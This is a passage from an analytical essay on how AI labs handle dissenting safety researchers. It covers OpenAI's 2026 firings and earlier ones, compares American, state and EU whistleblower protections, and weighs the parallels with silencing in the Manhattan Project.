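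On October 8 the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking the story about Astra's design that the news site The Information had published on September 1. They said the article had undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that nobody can monitor. Their account of each dismissal is different:

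- Korbak was in close contact with METR because the investigation depended on trust, and he tried to follow OpenAI's policies as they then stood. The company was still writing some of those policies during the investigation.
- Balesni was negotiating with other companies about preserving monitorability, in discussion with OpenAI's directors and senior executives. He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.
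- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it failed to do so. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The researchers also mentioned rumors about a shared board-level memo, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside auditors, preserve monitorability, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR.

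Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). He said OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI had fired the three researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

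OpenAI replied on October 9 that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a "significant breach of trust". It denied that the firings were related to safety concerns or speaking out. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on reports by TechCrunch and CNBC, describes an internal memo in which a research leader praised the three for their contributions to AI safety, agreed with the letter's recommendations, and wrote that OpenAI did not fire people for raising concerns. A spokesperson alleged a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, but OpenAI did not directly answer questions about which policies the three had broken.

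Neither side's account is complete. Korbak and Balesni do not deny sharing information with outsiders. They say that their jobs required it and that they followed the norms of the time, which could be true even if they broke a written rule. OpenAI has not said whether Korbak's contact with METR was one of the violations. It did not link the firings to METR when Forlini asked, although Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for that contact.

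OpenAI still has a serious case. Investigators of a break-in handle details that could help someone repeat it, and a company cannot protect those details if each employee decides alone what is safe to share. The researchers also wrote in their letter that until that week staff could disagree openly and raise safety concerns, which supports part of OpenAI's defense. Hundreds of their colleagues had signed a petition, so firing the researchers would make little sense as a general punishment for dissent. But a company that wanted quieter staff would need to punish only a few well-known people, and Wang had coined the term "pacing" that the petition made popular.

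According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI denied that it had abandoned its commitment to outside auditors. Two weeks later, on October 23, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still described the same two positions.

### Two earlier disputes

In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner of the superalignment team and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking confidential information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* notes that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Sutskever, who took part in the failed attempt to remove Altman.

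In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to some of the directors, and the company gave him a formal warning. He said the alleged leak was a document of safety ideas that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing a sensitive detail. He also said OpenAI had told him that the memo was why it fired him instead of warning him again. The company denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. As thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI #8*, the details come from Aschenbrenner himself.

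Aschenbrenner and Balesni both said they had removed sensitive material before sharing documents. OpenAI may have used the same pretext twice, or safety researchers may keep trusting their own judgment about what is sensitive, which confidentiality rules exist to prevent.

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in January 2026 after a leave of absence. She had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*. OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denied. If she did discriminate, her views on ChatGPT should not have protected her. If someone made up or exaggerated the complaint because of those views, the firing was retaliation. Outsiders have not seen the evidence behind the complaint.

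### Telling enforcement from retaliation

Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a lab punished an employee for breaking a rule or for criticizing the lab. In either case the lab will cite a rule, and the violation may be real. People who work on safety often discuss sensitive information with outsiders, so a determined manager could probably find a breach by almost any of them. The lab can also withhold details by citing the same confidentiality it accuses the employee of breaking.

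A pattern among the people it dismissed can mislead too. CNBC reported that Korbak, Balesni and Wang had all posted in September about safety or about slowing down. Suppose that 10 percent of a lab's employees have done so. If the lab fired three people at random, the chance that all three would be outspoken is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

But labs do not fire people at random for mishandling information. Suppose that among staff who regularly deal with outside evaluators, 60 percent have posted about safety. The chance is then:

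0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = about 0.22, or more than 1 in 5

These percentages are invented, but they show that a suspicious coincidence may have an innocent explanation. The timing is also ambiguous, because the three lost their jobs within weeks of both their posts and the leak about Astra. The leak would have given any company a reason to look into how its staff handled information.

Martin's double standard test would be more informative. Suppose that over two years a lab catches 40 employees sharing documents without approval. It fires three of the 30 who have never criticized it publicly and six of the 10 who have. If criticism made no difference, so large a gap would arise by chance only about once in 300 times. The lab might still reply that the critics had shared more sensitive documents, so an investigator would also have to compare the documents, and only the lab has the records needed for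 either comparison.

For the five disputed dismissals, some of the most useful evidence is quite specific.

| Employee | OpenAI's reason | The employee's answer | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Leaking confidential information | The document was harmless, and his memo to directors was the real cause | The document, and how OpenAI treated others who sought outside comments |
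| Ryan Beiermeister | Sexual discrimination | She denied it | The complaint, its date and the investigators' findings |
| Tomek Korbak | Mishandling sensitive information | Talking to METR was his job | His messages to METR and the rules in force when he sent them |
| Mikita Balesni | Mishandling sensitive information | He removed sensitive details and kept his managers informed | The materials he shared and his managers' replies |
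| Jasmine Wang | Mishandling sensitive information, including, by her account, opening an executive's email | She had asked to lose the access and reported her mistake | Her requests to the IT department and the email account's records |

Wang's case should be the easiest to check, because her requests and her message to the executive would normally carry dates. In Balesni's case, a reviewer could ask whether OpenAI disciplined any managers who had approved his work. If they approved it and kept their positions, the company would have to explain why it held only him responsible. A reviewer could also ask when OpenAI opened its investigation and whether the people who decided on the firings had discussed the researchers' public statements. Someone outside the company could examine all this without publishing secrets, but Bot Mutiny found no report of such a review by October 11.

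A chilling effect, unlike retaliation, does not require a motive. Wang wrote that the message to OpenAI's remaining staff was that people who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". She has an interest in saying so, and public testimony from people still at the company would be stronger evidence. But even if OpenAI fired her fairly, colleagues who know only that three people lost their jobs after working with outsiders may avoid all such work, including the kinds that the rules allow.

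## Laws and formal channels that protect dissenters

In most of the United States, an employer can fire someone for almost any reason, including criticism, unless a statute or contract forbids it. Whistleblower laws forbid firing an employee for telling someone with the power to act about wrongdoing or danger. They protect the employee's job but don't require anyone to accept the warning.

A whistleblower law has to specify who it covers, what they may report, to whom, how firmly they must believe it, what remedy they get for retaliation, and whether a contract can waive their rights. A gap in any of these can defeat an otherwise good claim. After accounting frauds at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to protect employees who reported fraud at publicly traded companies. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026), an analysis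 of a bill of that name, reports that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 Sarbanes-Oxley cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

### Federal employees and secret work

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most civilian employees of the executive branch who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds, abuse of authority, or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency, and then to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can order the employer to reinstate her with back pay.

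She may give unclassified information to a newspaper unless a statute forbids its release, but she must take classified information to an authorized recipient, such as her agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog. The act does not cover employees of the CIA, the National Security Agency or other intelligence agencies.

Congress created a separate route for intelligence staff in 1998. They can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. An urgent concern can be a serious abuse, a breach of law or a false statement to Congress, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. An analyst could report that officials had lied about a weapon's tests, but not argue that the country shouldn't build the weapon. Franck and Oppenheimer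 objected mainly to policies, so this route would have done little for them.

Separate whistleblower statutes cover contractors' employees. On July 20, 2026, the House unanimously passed the *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act*, according to the National Whistleblower Center (2026). The bill is intended to protect these employees when a federal employee orders a reprisal against them (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). That could matter at AI labs with government contracts, where an angry official might pressure the lab to punish a critic.

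### Why courts seldom review clearance decisions

Thomas Egan worked at a Navy submarine base in Washington State. The Navy denied him a security clearance, citing criminal convictions and a past drinking problem, and then dismissed him because his job required one. Egan was not a whistleblower, but his case matters to whistleblowers because the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 3, in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the Navy's reasons for denying the clearance. The board could review only matters such as whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures.

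Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the majority that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that granting one means predicting how a person will behave, which he thought outsiders lacked the expertise to do. He also held that the Constitution gives the president control over national security information, so outside bodies should not intervene unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise. His argument has some merit, because a board that restored a clearance would not have to answer for a later leak.

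An official who may not dismiss a critic for whistleblowing can instead revoke her security clearance and then dismiss her for lacking one. In *Hesse v. Department of State* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not hear an employee's claim that the State Department had suspended his clearance to punish whistleblowing.

In a 2012 directive, President Obama forbade agencies to use security clearance decisions as reprisals, and Congress wrote much of the ban into law in 2014. An employee can now appeal within the agency and then ask a panel of inspectors general to review the case, but cannot contest the merits of the clearance decision in court. The executive branch still reviews its own clearance decisions, as it did when the Atomic Energy Commission ruled on Oppenheimer.

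### California, New York and the European Union

Most people who build the leading AI models work in California. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code as the most important existing protection for them. The section covers employees who report a violation of any law or regulation to the government or inside the company, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

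SB 53, a California law on advanced AI in force since January 2026, fills a small part of that gap. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models may fall outside it. The danger they report must also come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Employees may also report breaches of SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics wanted.

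New York's general whistleblower law, Section 740 of its Labor Law, has no such threshold. It covers current and former employees and contractors who report lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They must usually try to tell their employer before going to a public body. Illinois uses nearly the same definition of danger.

The European Union's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects a wider group, including job applicants, volunteers and shareholders. Its protection for people who report breaches of the EU's AI Act began on August 2, 2026. The European Commission had opened a confidential channel for such reports in November 2025, so anyone who used it in the first eight months had to rely on other laws for protection. Authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, according to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz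 and Koch, 2026).

The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch advise against copying this protection in the United States because it would be unprecedented there, but both also worked on Gitau and colleagues' analysis, published the same month, which recommends it. It does have some precedent there, since in 2015 the Supreme Court sided with Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts in security on flights.

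### The bills in Congress

Senator Charles Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements in 2024, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on May 15, 2025. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect those who report security weaknesses that might let someone steal advanced AI, the subject of Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's directors.

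An employee who faced retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a jury if the department had not decided it within 180 days. She would have to show only that her report contributed to the employer's action. The employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. A lab could try to find that evidence in the records needed for Martin's double standard test.

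| | Federal Whistleblower Protection Act | California's SB 53 | New York's Section 740 | EU directive | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who? | Most federal civilian employees | Lab employees who work on critical safety risks | Current and former employees, contractors | Workers, contractors, applicants, shareholders and others | Current and former employees, contractors |
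| What? | Lawbreaking, serious mismanagement, specific dangers | Catastrophic dangers, breaches of SB 53 | Lawbreaking, specific dangers | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, poor responses to specific dangers, security weaknesses |
| To whom? | Managers, watchdogs, Congress, and the press if unclassified | Managers, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Supervisors, public bodies | Employer, authorities, sometimes the public | Managers, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
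| How firm a belief? | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| What remedy? | Reinstatement, back pay, damages | Court orders, legal fees | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages | Set by each country | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| Can a contract waive it? | No | No | No express rule | No | No |

None of these laws would clearly have covered Tomek Korbak's contact with METR, because an outside evaluator is not on any of the American lists. Gitau and colleagues point out that a researcher who tests a lab's model for an independent organization is neither the lab's employee nor its contractor, so they might also have no protection if they report that the lab misrepresented the results.

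Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but his bill went to the committee on health, education and labor. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote (*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026).

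The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Its whistleblower section copies most of Grassley's bill but defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law only. It also protects "any other lawful disclosure" of the kinds listed in the statute for federal employees, which include disclosures of specific dangers to public health and safety. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office mentions only violations of federal AI law. A court would have to decide how far the list written for federal employees protects private-sector engineers.

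The draft would also bar states for three years from specifically regulating AI model development. General laws like New York's would remain in force, but SB 53's employee protections might not.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of the draft as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill leaves out the whistleblower section and does not ban retaliation. It would instead let members of the public confidentially report a "critical safety incident" to a Commerce Department official. The official would have to review developers' reports but could choose whether to review the public's.

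None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) still compared the House-passed defense bill with the Senate committee's version. Congress often finishes the defense bill in December.

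### A danger that breaks no law

LawAI imagines a lab whose tests show that a model can, with a little manipulation, give very effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The lab plans to release the model anyway, and no American law forbids this. An engineer who helped train the model, but does not work on safety, fears that one such attack could kill 30 people. She tells her manager, who does nothing, and then she tells a federal agency.

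| Law or bill | Would it protect her? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower Protection Act | No | She is not a federal employee |
| California's Section 1102.5 | No | She reports no violation of law |
| California's SB 53 | No | Her job, the number of deaths and the type of weapon all fall outside it |
| New York's Section 740 | Probably, if she works there | The danger is specific and she told her employer first |
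| EU directive | Perhaps, if she works there | The AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to reduce systemic risks, so the release might break the law after all |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Probably | The danger is specific, if she reasonably believes the lab responded badly |
| Great American AI Act | Unclear | It depends on how courts apply the civil servants' list |
| FRONTIER Act | No | It does not ban retaliation |

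SB 53's catastrophic-risk protection would not cover her even if she were on the safety team and the toll were 200, because its list does not include conventional explosives. A California judge might still protect her under common law, which often forbids firings that violate a clear public policy, but she could not count on this when deciding whether to speak.

Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the words about an appropriate response from Grassley's bill. They argue that the engineer would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the lab's response was inadequate, and that a lab could defend itself by pointing to any response, however superficial. The engineer's burden may be lighter than they fear, because the bill protects her if she reasonably believes that a violation occurred. But nobody knows what counts as an appropriate response, and she might have to risk her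 job to find out.

### Formal dissent at NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

Some agencies let employees challenge a technical decision without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. At NASA, a team member who disagrees with a decision can accept it or register a formal dissent. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, then managers at the next level decide. The dissenter can appeal up to the head of the agency. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, managers at Marshall could keep Thiokol's objection from their superiors in Houston.

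In June 2006, three years after falling foam fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against the next shuttle launch because foam could break off again. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. For the same reason, the two men did not press their objection further. The shuttle returned safely, and Scolese later served as NASA's acting head.

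The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar procedure called a differing professional opinion. An employee submits a written objection and can suggest a member for the panel that reviews it. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used the procedure to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his opinion in 2014, and again on appeal.

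Scolese, O'Connor and Peck all got an answer on the merits, which Szilard never did. But people inside the dissenter's own agency decided each case, and such a procedure cannot correct an assumption that the whole agency shares.

### Reporting channels at AI labs

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly briefings for officers and directors. Ganz and Koch also want the channel to be independent of a company's executives and lawyers, and ideally run by the board.

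OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the scandal over its exit agreements. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found that none of the other six leading companies it assessed had published its whistleblowing policy in full. Publication matters because an employee needs to know, before she reports, who will read her complaint and whether the company promises not to punish her.

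These channels were designed mainly for reports of misconduct or danger. A researcher who thinks her lab is moving too fast has no obvious equivalent of NASA's dissent procedure, which requires a written answer from someone above the person who made the decision.

### Whether reporting pays

Ganz and Koch write that whistleblowers expose 40 percent of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. The figures appear to come from surveys of fraud examiners, in which many of the tips also come from customers and suppliers. These figures suggest that tips are useful to the public but don't show what happened to the people who gave them.

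*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. In 82 percent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the person said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. These were major scandals, so people who report smaller problems may fare better.

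The Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed federal employees in 1992 and 2010. In both years, about a third of those who believed others had identified them as the source of a report said they had faced reprisals or threats. The Whistleblower Protection Act had evidently not solved the problem after nearly two more decades in force. The board also found that whether the agency would act on a report mattered more to employees than fear of the consequences.

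Internal reporting channels seem to help companies. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied nearly two million internal reports and found that firms with more of them later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. Well-run firms may simply encourage more reports, so this doesn't prove that the channels prevented legal trouble.

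No study has compared similar dissenters at AI labs with and without these protections. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymized information about covered employees' reports every year from 2027, which should at least show whether anyone uses the law.

Even a successful claim may leave an AI researcher worse off. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data putting median pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, of which 44 to 57 percent is equity. Suppose that half is equity and that an engineer loses a year's pay. If a court counts only her salary, double back pay comes to:

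2 × $278,500 = $557,000

That only replaces what she lost, and she would be out of pocket if it took another year to find work. Counting the equity would double the award. Gitau and colleagues say the law is unsettled on unvested equity and want Congress to include it explicitly. They also want to protect visas, since a foreign researcher who loses her job may have to leave the country before her case ends.

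### Trade secrets and bad-faith claims

Employers worry that whistleblower laws will expose the trade secrets that nondisclosure agreements protect. LawAI agrees that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would go too far, partly because published details of a dangerous capability could help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. Confidential reports to the government avoid most of this risk if the agency receiving them can keep the information secure.

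Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who fears the lawful release of a model would not qualify. Grassley's bill would not clearly solve this, because it protects only a "lawful act" and has no provision on trade secret immunity. The engineer could describe the danger without revealing how the model works, but an agency might then be unable to judge whether she was right.

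Employers also fear that someone who expects to lose her job will file a report to make herself harder to fire. Gitau and colleagues propose that courts presume any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, which would strengthen that incentive. But the employer could rebut the presumption, and the employee would still have to show that she reasonably believed what she reported. Ganz and Koch would protect reports regardless of motive. This makes sense if the purpose is to learn about dangers, because a resentful employee can be right about one.

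New York deters baseless claims in another way, by letting judges order an employee to pay her employer's legal fees if her lawsuit had no basis in law or fact. Ganz and Koch oppose such rules and think only employees should be able to recover fees. An employee with an honest but weak case should be safe under the rule, but she may still decide not to sue because she might have to pay a large company's lawyers.

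## Comparing the silencing tools of state programs and AI labs

How likely a court is to help a dissenter depends on how the institution tried to silence her. A judge can strike down a contract clause but will seldom review whether an official had good reason to withdraw a security clearance. The table compares eight tools under American rules.

| Tool | Who uses it | What it threatens | How long it lasts | Who can review it | Does it stop people speaking to outsiders? |
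|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Government officials | Prosecution and loss of clearance | Until officials lift it (13 years for the Szilard petition) | The agency, then an interagency panel | Yes, about the marked information |
| Clearance removal | Government agencies | Secret work, and any job that requires it | Until the agency restores it | The agency and inspectors general. Courts mostly check procedure | No, but earlier secrecy duties continue |
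| Loss of funding | Funding agencies, lab executives | Staff, equipment, computing power | Until someone else pays | Usually nobody outside | No |
| Reassignment | Managers anywhere | Influence and standing | Until managers reverse it | Senior managers, sometimes labor officials or courts | No |
| Criminal penalty | Prosecutors and courts | Freedom and money | Years, with a record that lasts longer | Appeal courts | Yes, about protected information |
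| Nondisparagement terms | Companies | A lawsuit, and at OpenAI until 2024 vested equity | Often for life | Courts, if someone sues | Yes, even about public facts |
| Equity at risk | AI labs | Savings | Until the employee can sell | Courts, if the employee sues | Not directly, but speaking may be expensive |
| Dismissal for mishandling information | Agencies and AI labs | Salary, unvested equity, reputation | Usually permanent | The employer, sometimes labor officials or courts | No, but confidentiality duties continue |

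### Which tools are alike

Firing a researcher for mishandling information is the labs' closest equivalent to revoking a security clearance. In both cases the institution accuses the critic of breaking a security rule, holds most of the evidence, and may well be right. Oppenheimer had lied to security officers, and two of the safety researchers OpenAI fired in 2026 did not deny sharing information with outsiders. The Atomic Energy Commission published a transcript of its flawed hearing, but OpenAI has not said exactly which policies the researchers broke. Oppenheimer lost access to secret work throughout the government, while a fired AI researcher can apply to a competitor.

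State programs and AI labs can also cut dissenters' funding or reassign them, as any employer can. At an AI lab, computing power matters as much as a budget, because a safety team without enough of it cannot run its experiments. Arthur Tamplin could similarly do little at Livermore after losing nearly all his staff. Platformer described a familiar pattern at technology companies, where employees speak out and the company responds by "reorganizing the team out of existence" and making its work everyone's responsibility. A reorganization is harder to challenge than a demotion because it singles nobody out and managers can nearly always give a business reason for it.

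Nondisparagement agreements and classification restrict speech in different ways. Classification protects particular information, so Oppenheimer could criticize nuclear policy in *Foreign Affairs* as long as he revealed no secrets. A nondisparagement agreement covers more subjects, but it binds only the people who sign it, and the penalty for breaking it is usually milder. It can also be harder to detect, as OpenAI's was until May 2024.

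The state programs had no close equivalent to the threat of losing equity. Daniel Kokotajlo thought he was giving up equity worth about $2 million when he refused OpenAI's terms. The usual maximum fine for a person convicted of a federal felony is $250,000, an eighth as much. A lab can threaten to take more money than a court normally would, but it cannot imprison anyone.

Criminal penalties apply less readily to dissenters at AI labs than to those in state programs. Breaking a contract is not a crime, although stealing a trade secret is. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 allows up to ten years in prison for that theft, but prosecutors must prove that the thief intended to economically benefit someone other than the owner. An engineer who describes a danger without handing over designs would seldom meet that standard, but she may still fear prosecution if her contract mentions it and she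 has no lawyer.

### The argument for the parallel

Someone who thinks that AI labs silence dissent much as state programs did could argue as follows:

1. The people whom these tools restrain know most about the danger.
2. The penalty falls on them whether or not their objection is right.
3. Decision-makers and the public therefore lose information they need.

Lab employees know things that outsiders can't, such as what an unreleased model can do. In 2026 at least three labs found that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that their progress stayed secret for months. Outsiders who tested only the released models could not have known how far the work had gone. But employees have less advantage on the largest question, whether AI will kill everyone, because they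 too can only forecast. Leo Szilard knew far more about the bomb than Truman did, but probably less about whether Japan was ready to surrender.

OpenAI's old exit agreements penalized accurate criticism as well as inaccurate criticism, as nearly every confidentiality rule does, including the sensible ones. A rule that exempted correct warnings would need someone to decide which ones were correct. A penalty that applies whether or not the critic is right is therefore weak evidence of suppression. It matters more whether the critic has a permitted way to take the warning to someone who can act on it.

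Much criticism at AI labs also draws no known penalty. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July petition for tools to slow automated AI development, included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic. The Army did not help Szilard with his petition, but Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of this one, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

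This is good evidence that lab employees can speak in public about catastrophic risk, but weaker evidence that labs tolerate dissent. The statement asked the government to act and did not ask any lab to cancel a model, so it hardly objected to the employers' own plans. A company's help in drafting its employees' petition also doesn't show how the company would respond to a petition it disliked.

Whether silencing dissent deprives anyone of information they need depends on who makes the decision. Officials kept objections from their superiors, Truman in 1945 and the shuttle managers in Houston in 1986. At AI labs, the executives who make the decisions have often already heard the objections. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI and criticized its priorities, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said Leike was right. Regulators and the public may not know about such objections, although they would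 bear much of the harm.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the heads of the leading labs to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. They too individually make decisions that could harm millions of people, though the harm would come later, through people who misuse the models. Jacob Coxon made a similar complaint when he left Anthropic, in a statement published by Common Dreams. He called the race to superintelligence a gamble that "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its internal messaging system). If so few people decide, getting a warning to them is not enough.

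### Leaving and speaking out

The best argument against the parallel is that AI researchers can leave whenever they like and say why. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned in early 2026 over its deal with the Pentagon. According to Fortune (2026), she said that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal weapons that act without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got". Joseph Rotblat, who also left over the purpose of his work, could not tell even his friends at Los Alamos why, and Vladimir Pasechnik had to defect to leave.

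Employees also sometimes win, at least for a while. In 2018 Google declined to renew its work on Project Maven, a US military program that used AI to analyze drone images, partly because its staff objected. But in February 2025 Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance. A year later, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI signed a letter asking for limits on military AI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The Google signers were fewer than one in a thousand of Alphabet's employees, many of whom do not work on AI. Some signers withheld their names, probably because they thought signing openly could harm them.

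The freedom to leave has limits too. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a researcher who quits one in protest may have to either leave the field or help a competitor do much the same thing. Confidentiality agreements still bind people after they leave, so Coxon could not publish the details of an unreleased model to show his large audience why he was worried.

### Writers on the Manhattan Project comparison

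American officials mostly compare AI to the Manhattan Project when they want AI development to move faster. Gibbons notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Others use the comparison as a warning. Posner (2026), in *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?*, writes that the bomb's builders knew its risks better than anyone but "felt impotent" to impose limits, and that AI researchers are now raising alarms just as they did. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (Common Dreams, 2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson, that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a heavy responsibility. Szilard's career, from the Einstein letter to the petition, supports both views.

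In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) studied Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb to learn why scientists kept working on something they knew could wipe out humanity. Their reasons struck him as "eerily similar" to those of AI developers, though he expects some things to differ this time. In Scientific American, an AI scientist worried that colleagues were too detached from the effects of their work, and vowed "that we not repeat the nuclear weapons story". Both writers focus mainly on why people keep building, which is relevant to suppression because people who believe in the work need little silencing.

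Eric Ross addresses silencing more directly in Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*. He finds the parallels between the two technologies "striking", but writes that wartime secrecy suppressed the atomic scientists' dissent, whereas warnings about AI are "clear, public, and unequivocal". He overstates the suppression in 1945, since the government heard some of the objections and overruled them. But if years of public warnings have not slowed the AI race, silence cannot be the main thing sustaining it. A defender of the parallel could reply that the public has heard many general warnings but few specific facts.

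The historian Adam Tooze rejects the comparison as too comforting. In *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization* (2026), he argues that people reach for historical analogies with reassuring endings, and that the nuclear arms race is usually described as a danger that governments managed. He adds in Caixin's *No, the AI Race Is Not Today's “Manhattan Project”* (2026) that AI is unprecedented because it originated in the private sector, out of the same commercial logic as search engines and advertising. This is a strong objection to using the Manhattan Project to predict how the AI race will end, but a weaker one to comparing a dismissal with a revoked clearance, which does not require a happy ending. AI's private origin also helps explain why labs use contracts and shares where the Army used classification.

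According to Interconnects' *AI researchers' challenges*, many people on the Manhattan Project believed they had to succeed or die, while many AI researchers are pressing on even though success might hurt them. Groves could therefore appeal to a common enemy when he asked scientists to keep quiet. Lab executives can point to competitors or to China, but an employee who fears the technology more than the competition has less reason to accept that argument.

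### Clearances and classification at AI labs

The labs have mostly relied on private tools so far, but the government has begun to restrict their work on code-breaking. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency about their progress. They had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the labs to pause it. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has held back since October 2026 and that Google largely stopped in November. The public learned of the pauses from news reports that began on November 30.

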